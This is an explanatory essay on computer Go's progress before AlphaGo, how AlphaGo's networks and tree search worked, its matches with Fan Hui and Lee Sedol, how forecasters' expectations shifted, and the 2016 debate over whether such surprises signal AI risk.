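# Rapid capability jumps in game-playing AI and whether surprise at them is a safety signal

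## Computer Go before October 2015: strength, pace and forecasts

AlphaGo is a program that plays the board game Go, built by DeepMind, a London artificial-intelligence company that Google bought in 2014. In October 2015 it won all five formal games against Fan Hui, the European champion, a result made public three months later in *AlphaGo* (Silver and Hassabis, 2016). In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. No earlier program had beaten a professional on the full board without a head start, and several well-known specialists had expected the first such win to come about ten years later. Some researchers took the surprise as a warning. They argued that if an ability that looked distant could arrive this early, more dangerous abilities might too, and there might be little time left to learn to control AI. Others replied that a strong Go program is evidence only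 about Go. Newspapers were already covering the wider worry. On the eve of the match with Lee, Le Roux and Mollard (2016) reported for the agency AFP, in *Game over?*, that some experts expected machines smarter than humans within decades.

The argument combines surprise, trend breaks and danger, which are easier to judge separately. A surprise is an outcome to which a forecaster gave a low probability, so it depends on the forecaster as well as the technology. A trend break is progress well ahead of the earlier rate, and is naturally measured in years of progress at that rate. Either can happen without the other, since a program exactly on trend can surprise people who never looked at the trend, and an optimist may not be surprised by a real break. Whether either is evidence of danger is a separate question. For Go, the first things to establish are how strong the programs were before AlphaGo,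 how fast they were improving, and what people had predicted.

### The game, and why chess methods failed at it

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a grid, usually 19 lines by 19. Stones never move once placed, but a player who completely surrounds a group of the opponent's stones removes it, as Clark and Storkey (2014) explain in *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*. Each player tries to control as many points as possible by occupying or surrounding them. The game ends when both players pass, and they then count the points they control. Under Go's handicap system, a weaker player can start with extra stones on the board.

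*Go-bot, go* (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, 2014), an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, describes how chess programs became superhuman. All three writers had worked on their own Go program, Fuego. A chess program lists its legal moves, the replies to them and the replies to those, as deep as time allows. It scores the positions at the ends of the branches by adding up the values of the pieces, with a queen counting for more than a pawn, and adjusting for where they stand. It drops branches in which one side obviously plays badly. The programmers run it on the fastest machine they can get.

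The game tree in Go becomes unmanageably large within a few moves. A chess player chooses from roughly 40 moves each turn, while a Go player can have more than 250. Looking four moves ahead, two for each side, means considering about 2.6 million sequences in chess and 3.9 billion in Go, and a game of Go lasts about 350 moves.

Scoring positions was the bigger obstacle. All stones are alike, so counting them is of little use to a program. The value of a position depends on which groups will survive, and that may not become clear for another hundred moves. Strong humans judge this at a glance, but nobody could write down how they do it.

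Feng-hsiung Hsu, who had designed the chips for IBM's chess machine Deep Blue, still thought brute force might work. He had a "gut feeling" that a machine searching a trillion positions a second would play Go at the highest level, according to a passage that prostoalex posted to the news site Slashdot in *Cracking Go*. The programs that eventually became strong used a different approach.

### Elo points, stones and dan

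An Elo rating measures playing strength in such a way that the difference between two ratings gives the expected score. If one player stands $d$ points above another, the stronger player's expected score per game, with a win as 1 and a draw as one half, is

$$E = \frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

For a rating gap of 230 points, $10^{-230/400}$ is about 0.266, and 1 divided by 1.266 is about 0.79, so the stronger player should win about 79% of the games. Equal ratings give 50%, and a gap of 400 gives 91%.

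Go players measure gaps in strength with an older unit, the stone. If the weaker player needs three handicap stones to make a game even, the two are about three stones apart. DeepMind later equated one stone with about 230 Elo points, which means a player one stone stronger wins roughly four in five games played without a handicap.

Ranks are a third scale. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) explains that a beginner starts at 30 kyu and counts down to 1 kyu, then climbs the amateur dan grades from 1 to about 7, while professionals have a separate scale that ends at 9 dan. The professional grades are closer together. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* uses a rough conversion in which an amateur grade is worth one stone and a professional grade a third of a stone, so a professional 1 dan equals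 an amateur of 6⅓ dan, and a professional 9 dan equals an amateur of 9 dan. In 2014, a forecast of how long human champions would stay ahead of programs could depend on this difference in spacing.

No conversion makes the historical results fully comparable. The programs ran on hardware ranging from two-core laptops to large clusters, and their human opponents held ranks from several national systems and online servers. People who knew a program's habits could also exploit them, which is one reason the list of human–computer games at computer-go.info comes with a caution against reading too much into the results.

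### Thirty years at about a stone a year

By the standard estimate, Go programs improved by about one stone a year over the three decades before 2013, with better hardware behind perhaps half of the gain. The estimate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), a survey Katja Grace wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with risks from advanced AI.

The early part of that line, from 1980 on, is based on guesses by people who were around at the time. One of them, the Go programmer David Fotland, warned that the data are poor because programs seldom entered human tournaments and so had no ratings. The 1990s are better documented because of the Ing Cup, a computer tournament whose winner went on to play trainee professionals in their early teens, who were about amateur 6 dan. Prizes were larger for wins at smaller handicaps. The smallest handicap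 at which a program had won fell by a little under a stone a year, but unevenly. It dropped from seventeen stones to thirteen in one year and at another point did not change for three years.

A crude check suggests that the pace varied considerably around the average. At the end of 1997 Handtalk, then the leading program, was given an eleven-stone head start against such trainees and won two of three games, a result that computer-go.info converts to about 6 kyu. In 2009 the program Zen19 reached 1 dan on KGS, a server where people and programs play rated games. That is six grades in eleven or twelve years, or half of Grace's rate. The two scales do not match exactly, so the figure is approximate, but a slow period is consistent with other evidence. According to computer-go.info, faster processors did little for Go programs from about 2000 to 2006. Chess programs could use extra speed to search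 deeper, but this did not help Go programs that could not tell a good position from a bad one.

Monte Carlo tree search ended the stall. The French researcher Rémi Coulom gave it that name in 2006 and used it in his program Crazy Stone. It sidesteps the scoring problem: instead of judging an unfinished position, the program plays the game out to the end, many times over, and counts wins. Schaeffer and colleagues break each round into four steps:

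1. Starting from the current position, the program follows the tree of moves it has already looked at until it comes to the edge.
2. From there it plays random legal moves for both sides until the game is over. Programmers call this a rollout.
3. It records the win or loss at every position along the path back to the start, and forgets the random moves.
4. It adds one new position to the tree.

After many thousands of rounds the tree is lopsided, because the program puts more effort into moves that have done well while still sampling the ones it has hardly tried. It then plays the move with the most wins. Choosing by win percentage would be less reliable, because it would favor a move with 7 wins out of 10, which could easily be luck, over one with 65,000 out of 100,000.

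More computing power now improved play again, and rollouts are easy to split among many processors. In the middle of the range that Grace studied, a program beat a copy of itself with half the computing power about 65% of the time, or roughly 100 Elo points per doubling. The gain from each doubling shrank as computing power increased.

In August 2009 Fuego beat Chou Chun-hsun, one of the world's top players, in an even game on a small 9-by-9 board. On the full board, Zen19's rank on KGS rose from 1 dan in 2009 to 3 dan in 2010, 4 dan in 2011 and 5 dan in 2012, according to the blog post *Computers are very good at the game of Go*. Four grades in three years is somewhat faster than the old average.

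Server ranks may have overstated the programs' strength, however. John Tromp, an amateur of around 1 dan, had a $1,000 bet with Darren Cook that a computer would not beat him in a match, and in 2010 he won 4–0. In the forum thread *Computers reach 5d on KGS*, one player asked how that could happen if the bots were so strong. Tromp lost the rematch to Zen19 3–1 in January 2012, according to *Zen19 is now at 5-dan in Go*, a message to the Extropy mailing list.

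Then progress slowed. In March 2012, Zen beat Takemiya Masaki, a professional 9 dan, with a four-stone head start. A year later, Crazy Stone beat another 9 dan, Yoshio Ishida, also with four stones, so by that measure the gap had not narrowed. In July 2014, Schaeffer and colleagues called the best programs very strong amateurs and wrote that the rapid gains of the years after 2005 had given way to slower ones.

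Chess is a useful comparison because its record is longer and cleaner. By Grace's figures, chess programs gained around 50 Elo points a year for four decades. In May 1997 Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the reigning world champion, by 3½ to 2½. Yet AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, which follows the best program on a Swedish rating list from 1984 to 2018, finds no jump worth ten years of ordinary progress. The one jump that stands out, in 2008, was worth four years and was partly due to new hardware in the test. The list covers programs on standard computers, so it doesn't measure Deep Blue, which was a special-purpose machine. Still, it shows that a machine can win a famous match while the field as a whole improves at a nearly steady rate.

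### Deep networks, from late 2014

A neural network is a mathematical function with very many adjustable weights. Training adjusts the weights, using examples, to bring the network's outputs closer to the right answers. A *convolutional* network applies the same small pattern detectors across the whole input, which suits photographs and proved to suit Go boards too. A *deep* network has many layers of such detectors.

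When there are no right answers to copy, programmers can use reinforcement learning. The program acts, receives a reward such as a win, and adjusts its weights to make the choices that led to the reward more likely. When a program learns this way by playing against copies of itself, the method is called self-play.

Researchers had already trained neural networks to play Go in the 1990s. In 1994 Schraudolph and his colleagues trained a small convolutional network by self-play, and it beat a simple program called Wally. Two years later, NeuroGo reached about 13 kyu on the full board. In *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014) review these precursors and conclude that the networks had been too small, typically with a single hidden layer, and had not used recent computing power. Many researchers had instead concluded that no program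 could learn to evaluate Go positions.

In December 2014, two groups showed within days of each other that a large neural network could learn a great deal about Go by predicting the next move in games between strong human players. Clark and Storkey, at the University of Edinburgh, reasoned that Go programs might be lacking pattern recognition, since human experts depend on it and search programs hardly used it. Their network predicted 44.4% of moves correctly on one collection of games and 41.1% on another. It consistently beat GNU Go, a well-known program of the older type, without looking ahead.

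Maddison and colleagues, most of them at Google, trained a larger network of twelve layers on 160,000 games from KGS, and it predicted the expert's move 55% of the time. Aja Huang, a team member and amateur 6 dan, scored 52%, plus or minus six points, on a sample of the same positions. Without any search, the network won 97% of its games against GNU Go. Against Pachi, a tree-search program, it won 47% when Pachi made 10,000 rollouts a move but only 11% when Pachi made 100,000, so by itself it was still much weaker than the best programs.

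Their results improved markedly with network size. A three-layer network with 128 filters (pattern detectors) in each layer predicted 48.0% of moves and won 62% of its games against GNU Go. The twelve-layer version predicted 55.2% and won 97%. By the Elo formula, those win rates put the two networks about 530 points apart, or more than two stones by DeepMind's conversion, for a difference of seven percentage points in accuracy. A single opponent is a shaky basis for a rating, but the direction is clear. Clark and Storkey wrote that they had not reached the limit of what a bigger network could do, and Maddison and colleagues saw signs that theirs could improve. Maddison's group had also begun to combine the network with a tree search, and the combination beat the network alone in 87% of games.

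A reader of the technical literature at the end of 2014 could have known that large neural networks played Go surprisingly well, that they had room to improve, and that DeepMind was working on them. At least one outlet, MIT Technology Review, concluded in December that neural networks "look set to thrash" the best human players, according to a headline preserved on the Chessprogramming wiki.

The effect on playing strength became visible in public about a year later. *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction* (Tian and Zhu, 2015) presented Facebook's program darkforest. The version with tree search, darkfmcts3, beat Pachi in all 250 games with half as many rollouts as its opponent, and with a larger search it held a stable 5 dan on KGS. That was two or three dan better than a few months before, according to *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (Brundage, 2016), which the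 AI policy researcher Miles Brundage wrote on the eve of the match with Lee. In January 2016 Zen19X, an experimental version of Zen that reportedly also used neural networks, briefly reached 7 dan. DeepMind had by then beaten Fan Hui in private, but people who didn't know about that match could already see programs improving as much in months as they previously had in years. MIT Technology Review's *How Facebook's AI Researchers Built a Game-Changing Go Engine* suggested that humans might be about to lose their lead.

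### What people had predicted

The forecasts on record are remarks to reporters, a sentence in a book, forum posts and at least one proper extrapolation. Brundage collected several of them. Piet Hut's forecast comes from Smithsonian Magazine's *Google's New AI Can Beat Human Champions at the Game of Go*, and David Levy's from his own HuffPost column, *The Games Computers Play*.

| Date | Forecaster | Forecast for beating the best humans | Basis |
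|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Piet Hut, astrophysicist and Go enthusiast | Perhaps a hundred years, "maybe even longer" | Intuition |
| After 1994, repeatedly | David Levy, chess master and veteran of game-playing AI | 2035 "or thereabouts" | Personal judgement |
| 2011 | Hiroshi Yamashita, author of the Go program Aya | Four years | Extrapolation of programs' past progress |
| March 2012 | A Go player on an internet forum | About five years, "at least" | Guess, after Zen's handicap wins |
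| 2014 | Rémi Coulom, author of Crazy Stone, in Wired | Another decade or more | Personal judgement |
| 2014 | Nick Bostrom, philosopher, in *Superintelligence* | "About a decade", if the pace held | Extrapolation at one dan a year |
| July 2014 | Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto | "Eventually" | Personal judgement |
| 2015 | Michael Bowling, builder of a near-perfect poker program | Five years at most | Personal judgement, when Brundage asked him |

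Compared with the actual date of March 2016, Hut's forecast was about eighty years too late, Levy's nineteen and Coulom's at least eight. Yamashita's was one year too early. Brundage thinks this was roughly to be expected, because research on forecasting had already found that simple models tend to beat expert intuition. Coulom's case is the instructive one because he knew the subject well and had named the method that every strong program relied on. He gave his opinion in a year when progress with that method seemed to be slowing and the first deep-network papers had not yet appeared.

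Yamashita's forecast succeeded partly because two deviations from his projected trend roughly cancelled. Progress slowed after 2011, and then deep learning sped it up again. Brundage concedes that the same exercise a year before AlphaGo would probably have given a later date, although he doubts the date would have been ten years away.

Others who projected the trend at about the same time expected progress too soon. In an early 2012 poll in the forum thread *Computers reach 6d on KGS*, 22 of 27 voters predicted that a program would consistently hold 7 dan on KGS in less than two years. One of them had calculated estimates of fourteen and twenty-three months. Zen19X first reached that rank nearly four years later, and held it only briefly. The player who guessed "~5 years ahead, at least" in the thread *Provocative Question*, without calculating anything, came closer to the date of the Lee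 match.

Bostrom's forecast is also an extrapolation, and it missed by about eight years. His rate of one dan a year agrees with Grace's, so the error must be in his estimate of how far programs still had to go. They were then at amateur 5 or 6 dan. He may have counted each of the nine professional dan as a full step, which would leave ten more grades, but he did not explain his reasoning. By computer-go.info's conversion, each professional grade is worth only a third of a stone, so a professional 9 dan was three or four stones away. Handicap games give a similar estimate. The site treats a four-stone handicap as worth three and a half stones, so a program that won with four stones in March 2013 and improved by a stone a year would have drawn level in the autumn of 2016, a few months after the match with Lee.

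This calculation is easier in hindsight. It relies on single games against veterans past their prime, and the record from 2012 to 2014 gave little reason to expect a gain of one stone a year. But anyone could have done it at the time, and it would have given a date much less than a decade away.

A change in effort was harder to predict from charts of past results. Grace had noted in 2013 that individuals, pairs or university groups wrote most Go programs. Their progress was weak evidence of what would happen if a large company took an interest. Alex Champandard, who works on AI for games, recalled that experts at a gathering about a year before AlphaGo's announcement generally agreed that a concerted push by Google or a similar company could speed up progress. Bowling's forecast of five years at most, which proved correct, dates from about the same time.

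It is hard to say how surprised experts were, because Brundage knew of no rigorous effort to collect their opinions on computer Go. He dismissed the claim that specialists had thought the win was far off, saying it rested on "cherry-picked and unscientific expert polls". His own examples have a similar problem, since he published Bowling's estimate only after Fan Hui had lost, when a short forecast looked wise. None of the forecasts in the table gives a probability, either. "A decade or more" is compatible with either a 2% or a 20% chance of a win by 2016, and AlphaGo's win would be much more surprising if the forecaster had meant 2%.

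## AlphaGo's two matches and how forecasts moved

On 27 January 2016 DeepMind disclosed that AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui the previous October and announced a match with Lee Sedol for March. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, published in Nature the same week, described the program's design. The design relied on methods that Go programmers already knew, chiefly Monte Carlo tree search and large convolutional networks. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, finds no single new invention in AlphaGo and says that DeepMind refined existing methods and made them work together.

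### Learning from human games, then from self-play

AlphaGo's policy network takes a position and returns a probability for every legal move. DeepMind first trained it to imitate people, using 160,000 games by players ranked 6 to 9 dan on the KGS server, as *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021) describes. Those games supplied 28.4 million pairs of a position $s$ and the move $a$ that a person had played there. Training sampled the pairs at random and adjusted the network's weights, $\sigma$, a little each time. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go*, give the rule as

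$$\Delta\sigma \propto \frac{\partial \log p_\sigma(a \mid s)}{\partial \sigma}$$

where $p_\sigma(a \mid s)$ is the probability the network gives to the human's move. Each step changes the weights in the direction that makes that move more probable.

The network had thirteen layers and took three weeks to train. It predicted the human move in 57% of positions held back from training. That was about two percentage points above the best published figure, the 55% reported in December 2014 by Maddison and colleagues, several of whom went on to build AlphaGo. Silver and Hassabis gave the previous record as 44%, which matches Clark and Storkey's network and makes the improvement look larger than it was.

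A perfect imitator of strong amateurs would still play like a strong amateur. To get past that, DeepMind made a copy of the network and trained it by self-play. In each round the current version played 128 games against a randomly chosen earlier version, and every 500 rounds a new version joined the pool of opponents. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the variety of opponents kept the training stable and stopped the network from overfitting, which here means learning tricks that work only against its latest self. The weights of the copy, $\rho$, changed according to

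$$\Delta\rho \propto \frac{\partial \log p_\rho(a_t \mid s_t)}{\partial \rho}\,\bigl(z_t - v(s_t)\bigr)$$

Here $z_t$ is $+1$ if the player who made move $a_t$ went on to win and $-1$ if that player lost. A win makes all of the winner's moves more probable, including the bad ones. But bad moves appear more often in lost games, so their probability falls over many games. The term $v(s_t)$ is the expected result from position $s_t$, and subtracting it means that a win from a position already likely to be won changes the move probabilities only a little. DeepMind set this term to zero in a first run and included it in a second, which helped slightly.

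Plaat reports that this stage took one day and 10,000 rounds, or 1.28 million games. *Reinforcement Learning in Strategy-Based and Atari Games* (2025) reports that the resulting network won 80% of its games against the one trained only on human moves. Without looking ahead, it won 85% of its games against Pachi, the tree-search program that earlier networks had struggled with.

Plaat, and Wu and colleagues, both compare that 85% with 11% for the network trained only on human games. The 11% probably belongs to a different network, because Maddison and colleagues had reported exactly that figure for their 2014 network when Pachi made 100,000 rollouts a move. Going from 11% to 85% against the same opponent would also be a gain of about 660 Elo points, while the self-play network's 80% win rate against the network trained only on human games implies a gain of only about 240. The 80% is therefore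 the safer measure of what self-play added.

### Thirty million games to train the value network

The value network takes a position and returns a single number estimating who will win. Earlier Go programs had lacked this positional judgement.

The human games were poor training material for the network. The 28.4 million positions came from only 160,000 games, an average of about 177 per game, and all the positions from a game shared one result. Because successive positions differ by a single stone, a network can learn to recognize a game and memorize who won it without learning much about why. It would then do well on games it had trained on and badly on new ones.

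To address this, DeepMind had the self-play network play 30 million new games against itself and used one position from each, so that every position the value network trained on had a separate result. DeepMind then trained the value network for a week on 50 graphics processors to reduce the squared difference between its estimate and the actual result.

The network learned to predict who wins when the self-play network plays both sides. DeepMind used this prediction to approximate who would win with perfect play, which nobody can calculate.

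### How the search chose a move

AlphaGo also needed something much faster than either network for playing games out to the end. Its *rollout policy* uses only small patterns of stones. It predicts the move a human played only 24% of the time, but it chooses a move in two millionths of a second, about 1,500 times as fast as the policy network.

The search keeps the four steps of ordinary Monte Carlo tree search, with the networks inserted:

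1. From the current position, AlphaGo follows the tree of positions it has already examined, choosing at each point the move with the highest score under the rule below.
2. When enough simulations have reached a position at the edge of the tree, AlphaGo adds the positions that follow it, and the policy network gives each possible move a starting probability.
3. AlphaGo evaluates the position at the edge in two ways. The value network gives an estimate $v$, and the rollout policy plays the game out to a result $z$.
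4. AlphaGo adds the combined value to the record of every move on the path back to the start.

*Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2021) gives the combined value as

$$V = (1-\lambda)\,v + \lambda z$$

and DeepMind set $\lambda$ to 0.5, so the estimate and the rollout counted equally.

The rule for choosing a move in the first step, which *Alphazzle* (2023) attributes to AlphaGo, is to take the move $a$ with the largest value of

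$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the average result of the simulations that tried the move, from $-1$ for a certain loss to $+1$ for a certain win. The rest of the formula is a bonus for exploring. It depends on the policy network's probability for the move, $P(s,a)$, and shrinks as $N(s,a)$, the number of times the search has tried the move, goes up. $N(s)$ is the number of simulations that passed through the position. The constant $c$ controls how much the program explores, and AlphaGo used 5, which Plaat considers high for a Go program.

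Suppose a position has two sensible moves and the search has already run 100 simulations from it. The numbers are made up.

| | Move A | Move B |
|---|---|---|
| Policy network's probability, $P$ | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Simulations so far, $N$ | 80 | 20 |
| Average result, $Q$ | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Bonus | 5 × 0.70 × 10 ÷ 81 = 0.43 | 5 × 0.30 × 10 ÷ 21 = 0.71 |
| Total | 0.83 | 0.86 |

A has the better results and the higher probability, but the search tries B next because it has visited B far less often. If the value network then gives the new position 0.2 and the rollout ends in a loss, the combined value is half of 0.2 plus half of $-1$, or $-0.4$. B's average drops to 0.12 and its total to 0.81, so the search goes back to A.

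When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most often, according to the notes *how does alphago work* (2025). In the notes' example, it plays move A, which leads by 80 simulations to 21.

With enough simulations, the rule lets the search choose a move that the policy network rated as unlikely. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of one in a thousand, and the search has never tried it. After 100 simulations, the move's bonus is only 0.05, which is too small for the search to try it. After 100,000 simulations, the bonus is about 1.6, and the search will almost certainly try the move. If the results are good, the search keeps returning to it, and AlphaGo may play it.

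DeepMind used the policy network trained on human games for these probabilities, even though the self-play version was the better player. According to Plaat, DeepMind's explanation was that the human-trained network spreads probability over more moves, while the self-play version concentrates it on one. Plaat still finds the choice surprising and thinks it needs more study.

### The tests against other programs and Fan Hui

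The components, taken one at a time, compare as follows.

| Component | Training material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout policy | Human games | Predicts 24% of human moves |
| Policy network, human games only | 28.4 million positions | Predicts 57% of human moves |
| Policy network after self-play | 1.28 million further games | Beats Pachi in 85% of games without search |
| Value network | 30 million positions, one from each self-play game | Estimates the winner; does not choose moves by itself |
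| Whole program on one machine | All of the above | Wins 499 of 500 games against other Go programs |

Plaat adds that the program became weaker each time DeepMind switched off part of the system, so none of the networks was redundant. AlphaGo's 499 wins in 500 games show that it was much stronger than the other programs, but they don't reliably show how much, since one more loss would have doubled its loss rate. DeepMind therefore also gave the other programs a four-stone head start, and AlphaGo still beat them.

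A version of AlphaGo running on many machines, with 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors, was even stronger. It played Fan Hui, a professional 2 dan, behind closed doors in London from 5 to 9 October 2015. Fan lost the first game by two and a half points and resigned the other four.

Five wins over one player are not enough to estimate a rating very precisely. *AI in Human-computer Gaming* puts the complete program at professional 1 to 3 dan, while Plaat reads DeepMind's chart as showing about professional 5 dan. The lower estimate may refer to AlphaGo running on a single machine and the higher one to AlphaGo running on a cluster. Even the higher estimate put AlphaGo well below Lee Sedol, a 9 dan with 18 international titles.

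### Seoul, 9 to 15 March

Lee and AlphaGo played five games at a hotel in Seoul for a million-dollar prize. The match used Chinese rules, which gave White 7.5 points for moving second, and each side had two hours plus overtime. Aja Huang of DeepMind placed the program's stones.

AlphaGo won the first three games, lost the fourth and won the fifth. All five ended in resignation. After the first game, the professional Cho Hanseung said that the program had improved greatly since October.

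AlphaGo played the most famous move of the match, move 37, in game two. It was a *shoulder hit*, a stone placed diagonally above one of Lee's, on the fifth line from the edge. Most professionals would not have considered playing there. Michael Redmond, a 9 dan professional commentating on the game, called the move "creative" and "unique", and Lee took unusually long to reply.

It is less clear that the move won the game. An Younggil, a professional 8 dan, admired it but also called Lee's answer "exquisite", and he thought the lead changed hands several times afterwards. Lee said he had never felt ahead. Hassabis said that from about the middle of the game, when the commentators still could not tell who was leading, the program calculated that it would probably win.

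Commentators had trouble judging AlphaGo's moves partly because its objective differed slightly from what they expected. Wu and colleagues explain that programs using Monte Carlo tree search maximize the probability of winning, regardless of the margin. AlphaGo would choose a 99% chance of winning by one and a half points over an 80% chance of winning by twenty. Several of its moves looked like mistakes because they gave away points it did not need.

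In game four Lee played White's move 78, which Go players still regard as brilliant, and AlphaGo resigned about a hundred moves later. AlphaGo's design suggests one way this can happen. The search uses the policy network to choose which replies to focus on, and that network learned from what people usually play. If people rarely find the best reply, the search may give it too few simulations to show how good it is. Narrowing the search this way spares AlphaGo from examining hundreds of moves in every position, but it can also make AlphaGo miss the best one. This is an inference from the design, and a single lost game cannot confirm it.

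The loss was also the only direct evidence in the match that AlphaGo could be beaten. Without it, forecasters would have known that the program was stronger than Lee but would have had no upper limit on the gap.

### January: would it happen in 2016?

Two public forecasting sites had questions on Go in early 2016. Metaculus lets anyone enter a probability and combines the answers. Good Judgment Open works in much the same way and grew out of research that identified *superforecasters*, people with exceptionally good forecasting records.

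Later accounts put Metaculus at 20 to 30% before the Fan Hui news, about 90% after it, and 64% on the eve of the Lee match. These figures must come from different questions. The first question opened before 27 January, when the public did not know there would be a match with Lee, and it covered all of 2016. The 64% was for AlphaGo to win the March match, and that forecast had been fairly stable in the weeks before. The later accounts give the first question's time limit but don't specify which human opponents would have counted.

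The two forecasts are compatible. Suppose the same people held both views, and that beating Lee would have settled the first question. A 90% chance of success in 2016 and a 64% chance in March leave a 26% chance of a first success later in the year. That could only happen in the 36% of cases where Lee won the match, so the forecasters would have expected AlphaGo or another program to succeed by December in about 72% of those cases. This was plausible, since AlphaGo was improving quickly and had Google's money behind it.

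The January news changed minds a great deal. A move from 20% to 90% shifts the odds from 4 to 1 against to 9 to 1 in favor, a factor of 36. Starting from 30%, the factor is 21. The first even-game win over a professional arguably justified an update of that size, though few single pieces of news about a technology can.

The starting figure of 20 to 30% was already quite high for a single year, however. If the chance had been the same every year, the forecasters would have expected an even chance of a win within two or three years. On the same assumption, someone who expected an even chance within ten years would have given only about 7% for 2016. The Metaculus forecasters were surprised in January that the win looked so close, but they had not been expecting to wait a decade, as Rémi Coulom had in 2014.

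Part of the surprise also came from secrecy. DeepMind waited nearly sixteen weeks to announce the result, so a forecaster who entered 20% in early January did not know that the program had already beaten a professional five times.

### March: would AlphaGo beat Lee?

People who knew Go or game-playing AI were divided after the January announcement. Lee predicted he would win in a landslide. Jonathan Schaeffer, a Canadian AI specialist who had co-written the 2014 IEEE Spectrum article on computer Go, compared AlphaGo to a child prodigy who lacked experience and expected Lee to win. Hajin Lee, a professional player and the secretary-general of the International Go Federation, gave each side an equal chance.

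The published games supported the sceptics. Experts found mistakes in AlphaGo's play against Fan, especially in its sense of the whole board, and Fan was ranked only 633rd in the world. A 9 dan is four professional grades above a 5 dan, a gap of about 307 Elo points on the rough conversion of a third of a stone per grade. Under the Elo formula, the weaker player should win around 15% of single games and only 2 or 3% of five-game matches. The chance would be lower still against one of the best 9 dans in the world.

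So 64% was a reasonable forecast only if AlphaGo had improved a lot since October, or if its rating was too low. Outsiders did not know which, but DeepMind had had five months to improve it. Forecasters could also treat DeepMind's willingness to hold a heavily publicized match as some evidence of AlphaGo's strength. Good Judgment Open's forecast was almost the same as Metaculus's, at 65% on 8 March, and had been near that level since early February.

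Forecasters gave AlphaGo a 64% chance of winning, so its victory was not a surprise, though the 4–1 score was a little less expected. A player who wins 58% of games has roughly a 64% chance of winning a five-game match and about a 30% chance of winning at least four games. That calculation assumes the forecasters knew how strong AlphaGo was. Many were probably unsure whether it was much weaker or much stronger than Lee, so a lopsided score either way would have seemed more likely to them.

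The March result surprised Schaeffer, Lee and others who had expected a human victory. They gave no probabilities, so it is impossible to say how big the surprise was.

### A disputed recollection

The difference between January and March came up several years later in a debate over whether AI progress would be gradual. The debate was between Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts that AlphaGo was one of Yudkowsky's preferred examples of sudden improvement. At the end of 2021, he recalled that superforecasters had given AlphaGo a 20% chance of beating Lee. He said he had bet along with them at the time, and he thought the result showed they had done badly in this case.

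A reader checked the two sites, found figures of 64% and 65%, and called the statement false. The reader added that if Yudkowsky had misremembered his evidence that AlphaGo was surprising, and the forecasters had in fact favored AlphaGo, then the episode was a small reason to trust superforecasters more and Yudkowsky less.

Yudkowsky replied that both sites were open to everyone, so their averages did not show what superforecasters had believed. He still remembered superforecasters being at around 20%, and pointed to a comment by one of them on Good Judgment Open. He conceded that he might be wrong about having read it at the time, but said he would be surprised to misremember so badly, since he had bet on the match himself and advised others to bet.

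The available numbers are consistent with both versions. On Metaculus, a noticeable group of forecasters gave about 20%, although more than 80% of participants gave a higher probability. Yudkowsky could easily have read or talked to people in the smaller group, which would explain his memory. Showing that superforecasters as a whole agreed with that group would require separate figures for the superforecasters on Good Judgment Open.

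Even if he was right about the 20%, AlphaGo's victory was weak evidence against the people who gave that forecast, because events with a probability of one in five are common. The victory was 3.2 times as likely under a forecast of 64% as under one of 20%, so it favors the 64% forecast only moderately.

Others in the exchange suggested that Yudkowsky had remembered a real shift but attached it to the wrong match. They said the jump on Metaculus from about 20% to 90% came with the Fan Hui news, and that his argument required only that forecasters had been surprised at some point. This is a fair defense of the claim that AlphaGo surprised people, but it doesn't support the claim that forecasters misjudged the match with Lee. By March, both crowds had taken the January news into account and made AlphaGo the favorite.

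## The 2016 argument from surprise to safety

In March 2016, reporters covering the match with Lee still compared it with the older expectation that such a win was a decade away. They asked AI researchers what the early result meant, and some researchers linked the speed of progress to safety.

### What researchers told reporters

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook, linked surprise to safety most directly. On 12 March, the day AlphaGo won its third game, he told AFP by email that progress "much faster than expected" made the question of the long-term outcome "more urgent". He added that keeping increasingly powerful systems completely under human control would take a new discipline of research (Le Roux, 2016, *Rise of the Machines*).

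Russell had been more cautious in January. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from new technology, asked several researchers about the Fan Hui result for *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* (Conn, 2016). Russell said it was too early to compare the result with Kasparov's defeat, because the best Go players were considerably stronger than Fan.

Bart Selman, another AI researcher, told FLI in January that AlphaGo was a bigger technical advance than Deep Blue because it combined deep learning with a search method. After Lee lost the first game, Selman said the win suggested that progress was "clearly accelerating", according to *The Human Dethroning Continues* (Conn, 2016). One win can't establish that progress is accelerating. Doing so requires at least two rates of progress measured in the same way, and Selman gave none.

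A week after the match, Victoria Krakovna, a machine-learning researcher and co-founder of FLI, said in *AlphaGo and AI Fears* (Conn, 2016) that if combining known parts could produce advances this large, general AI might need fewer new breakthroughs than people had believed. Russell agreed that the design contained nothing radically new and that the techniques might be more powerful than researchers had thought. Most of the techniques were old, and Conn dates tree search to 1913, neural networks to the 1940s and reinforcement learning to the 1950s.

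Russell also explained that the result surprised people in the field because they had assumed a strong Go program would have to break the board into parts, as a human player does, and recombine them to judge a move. Nobody knew how to make a program do that, so they expected to wait for a new technique. Russell had been hoping for one because he thought AI would need something similar to deal with the real world. AlphaGo won without such a technique. This is mixed evidence for Krakovna's inference, because experts were wrong that Go required the breakthrough, but AI may still need it for the real world.

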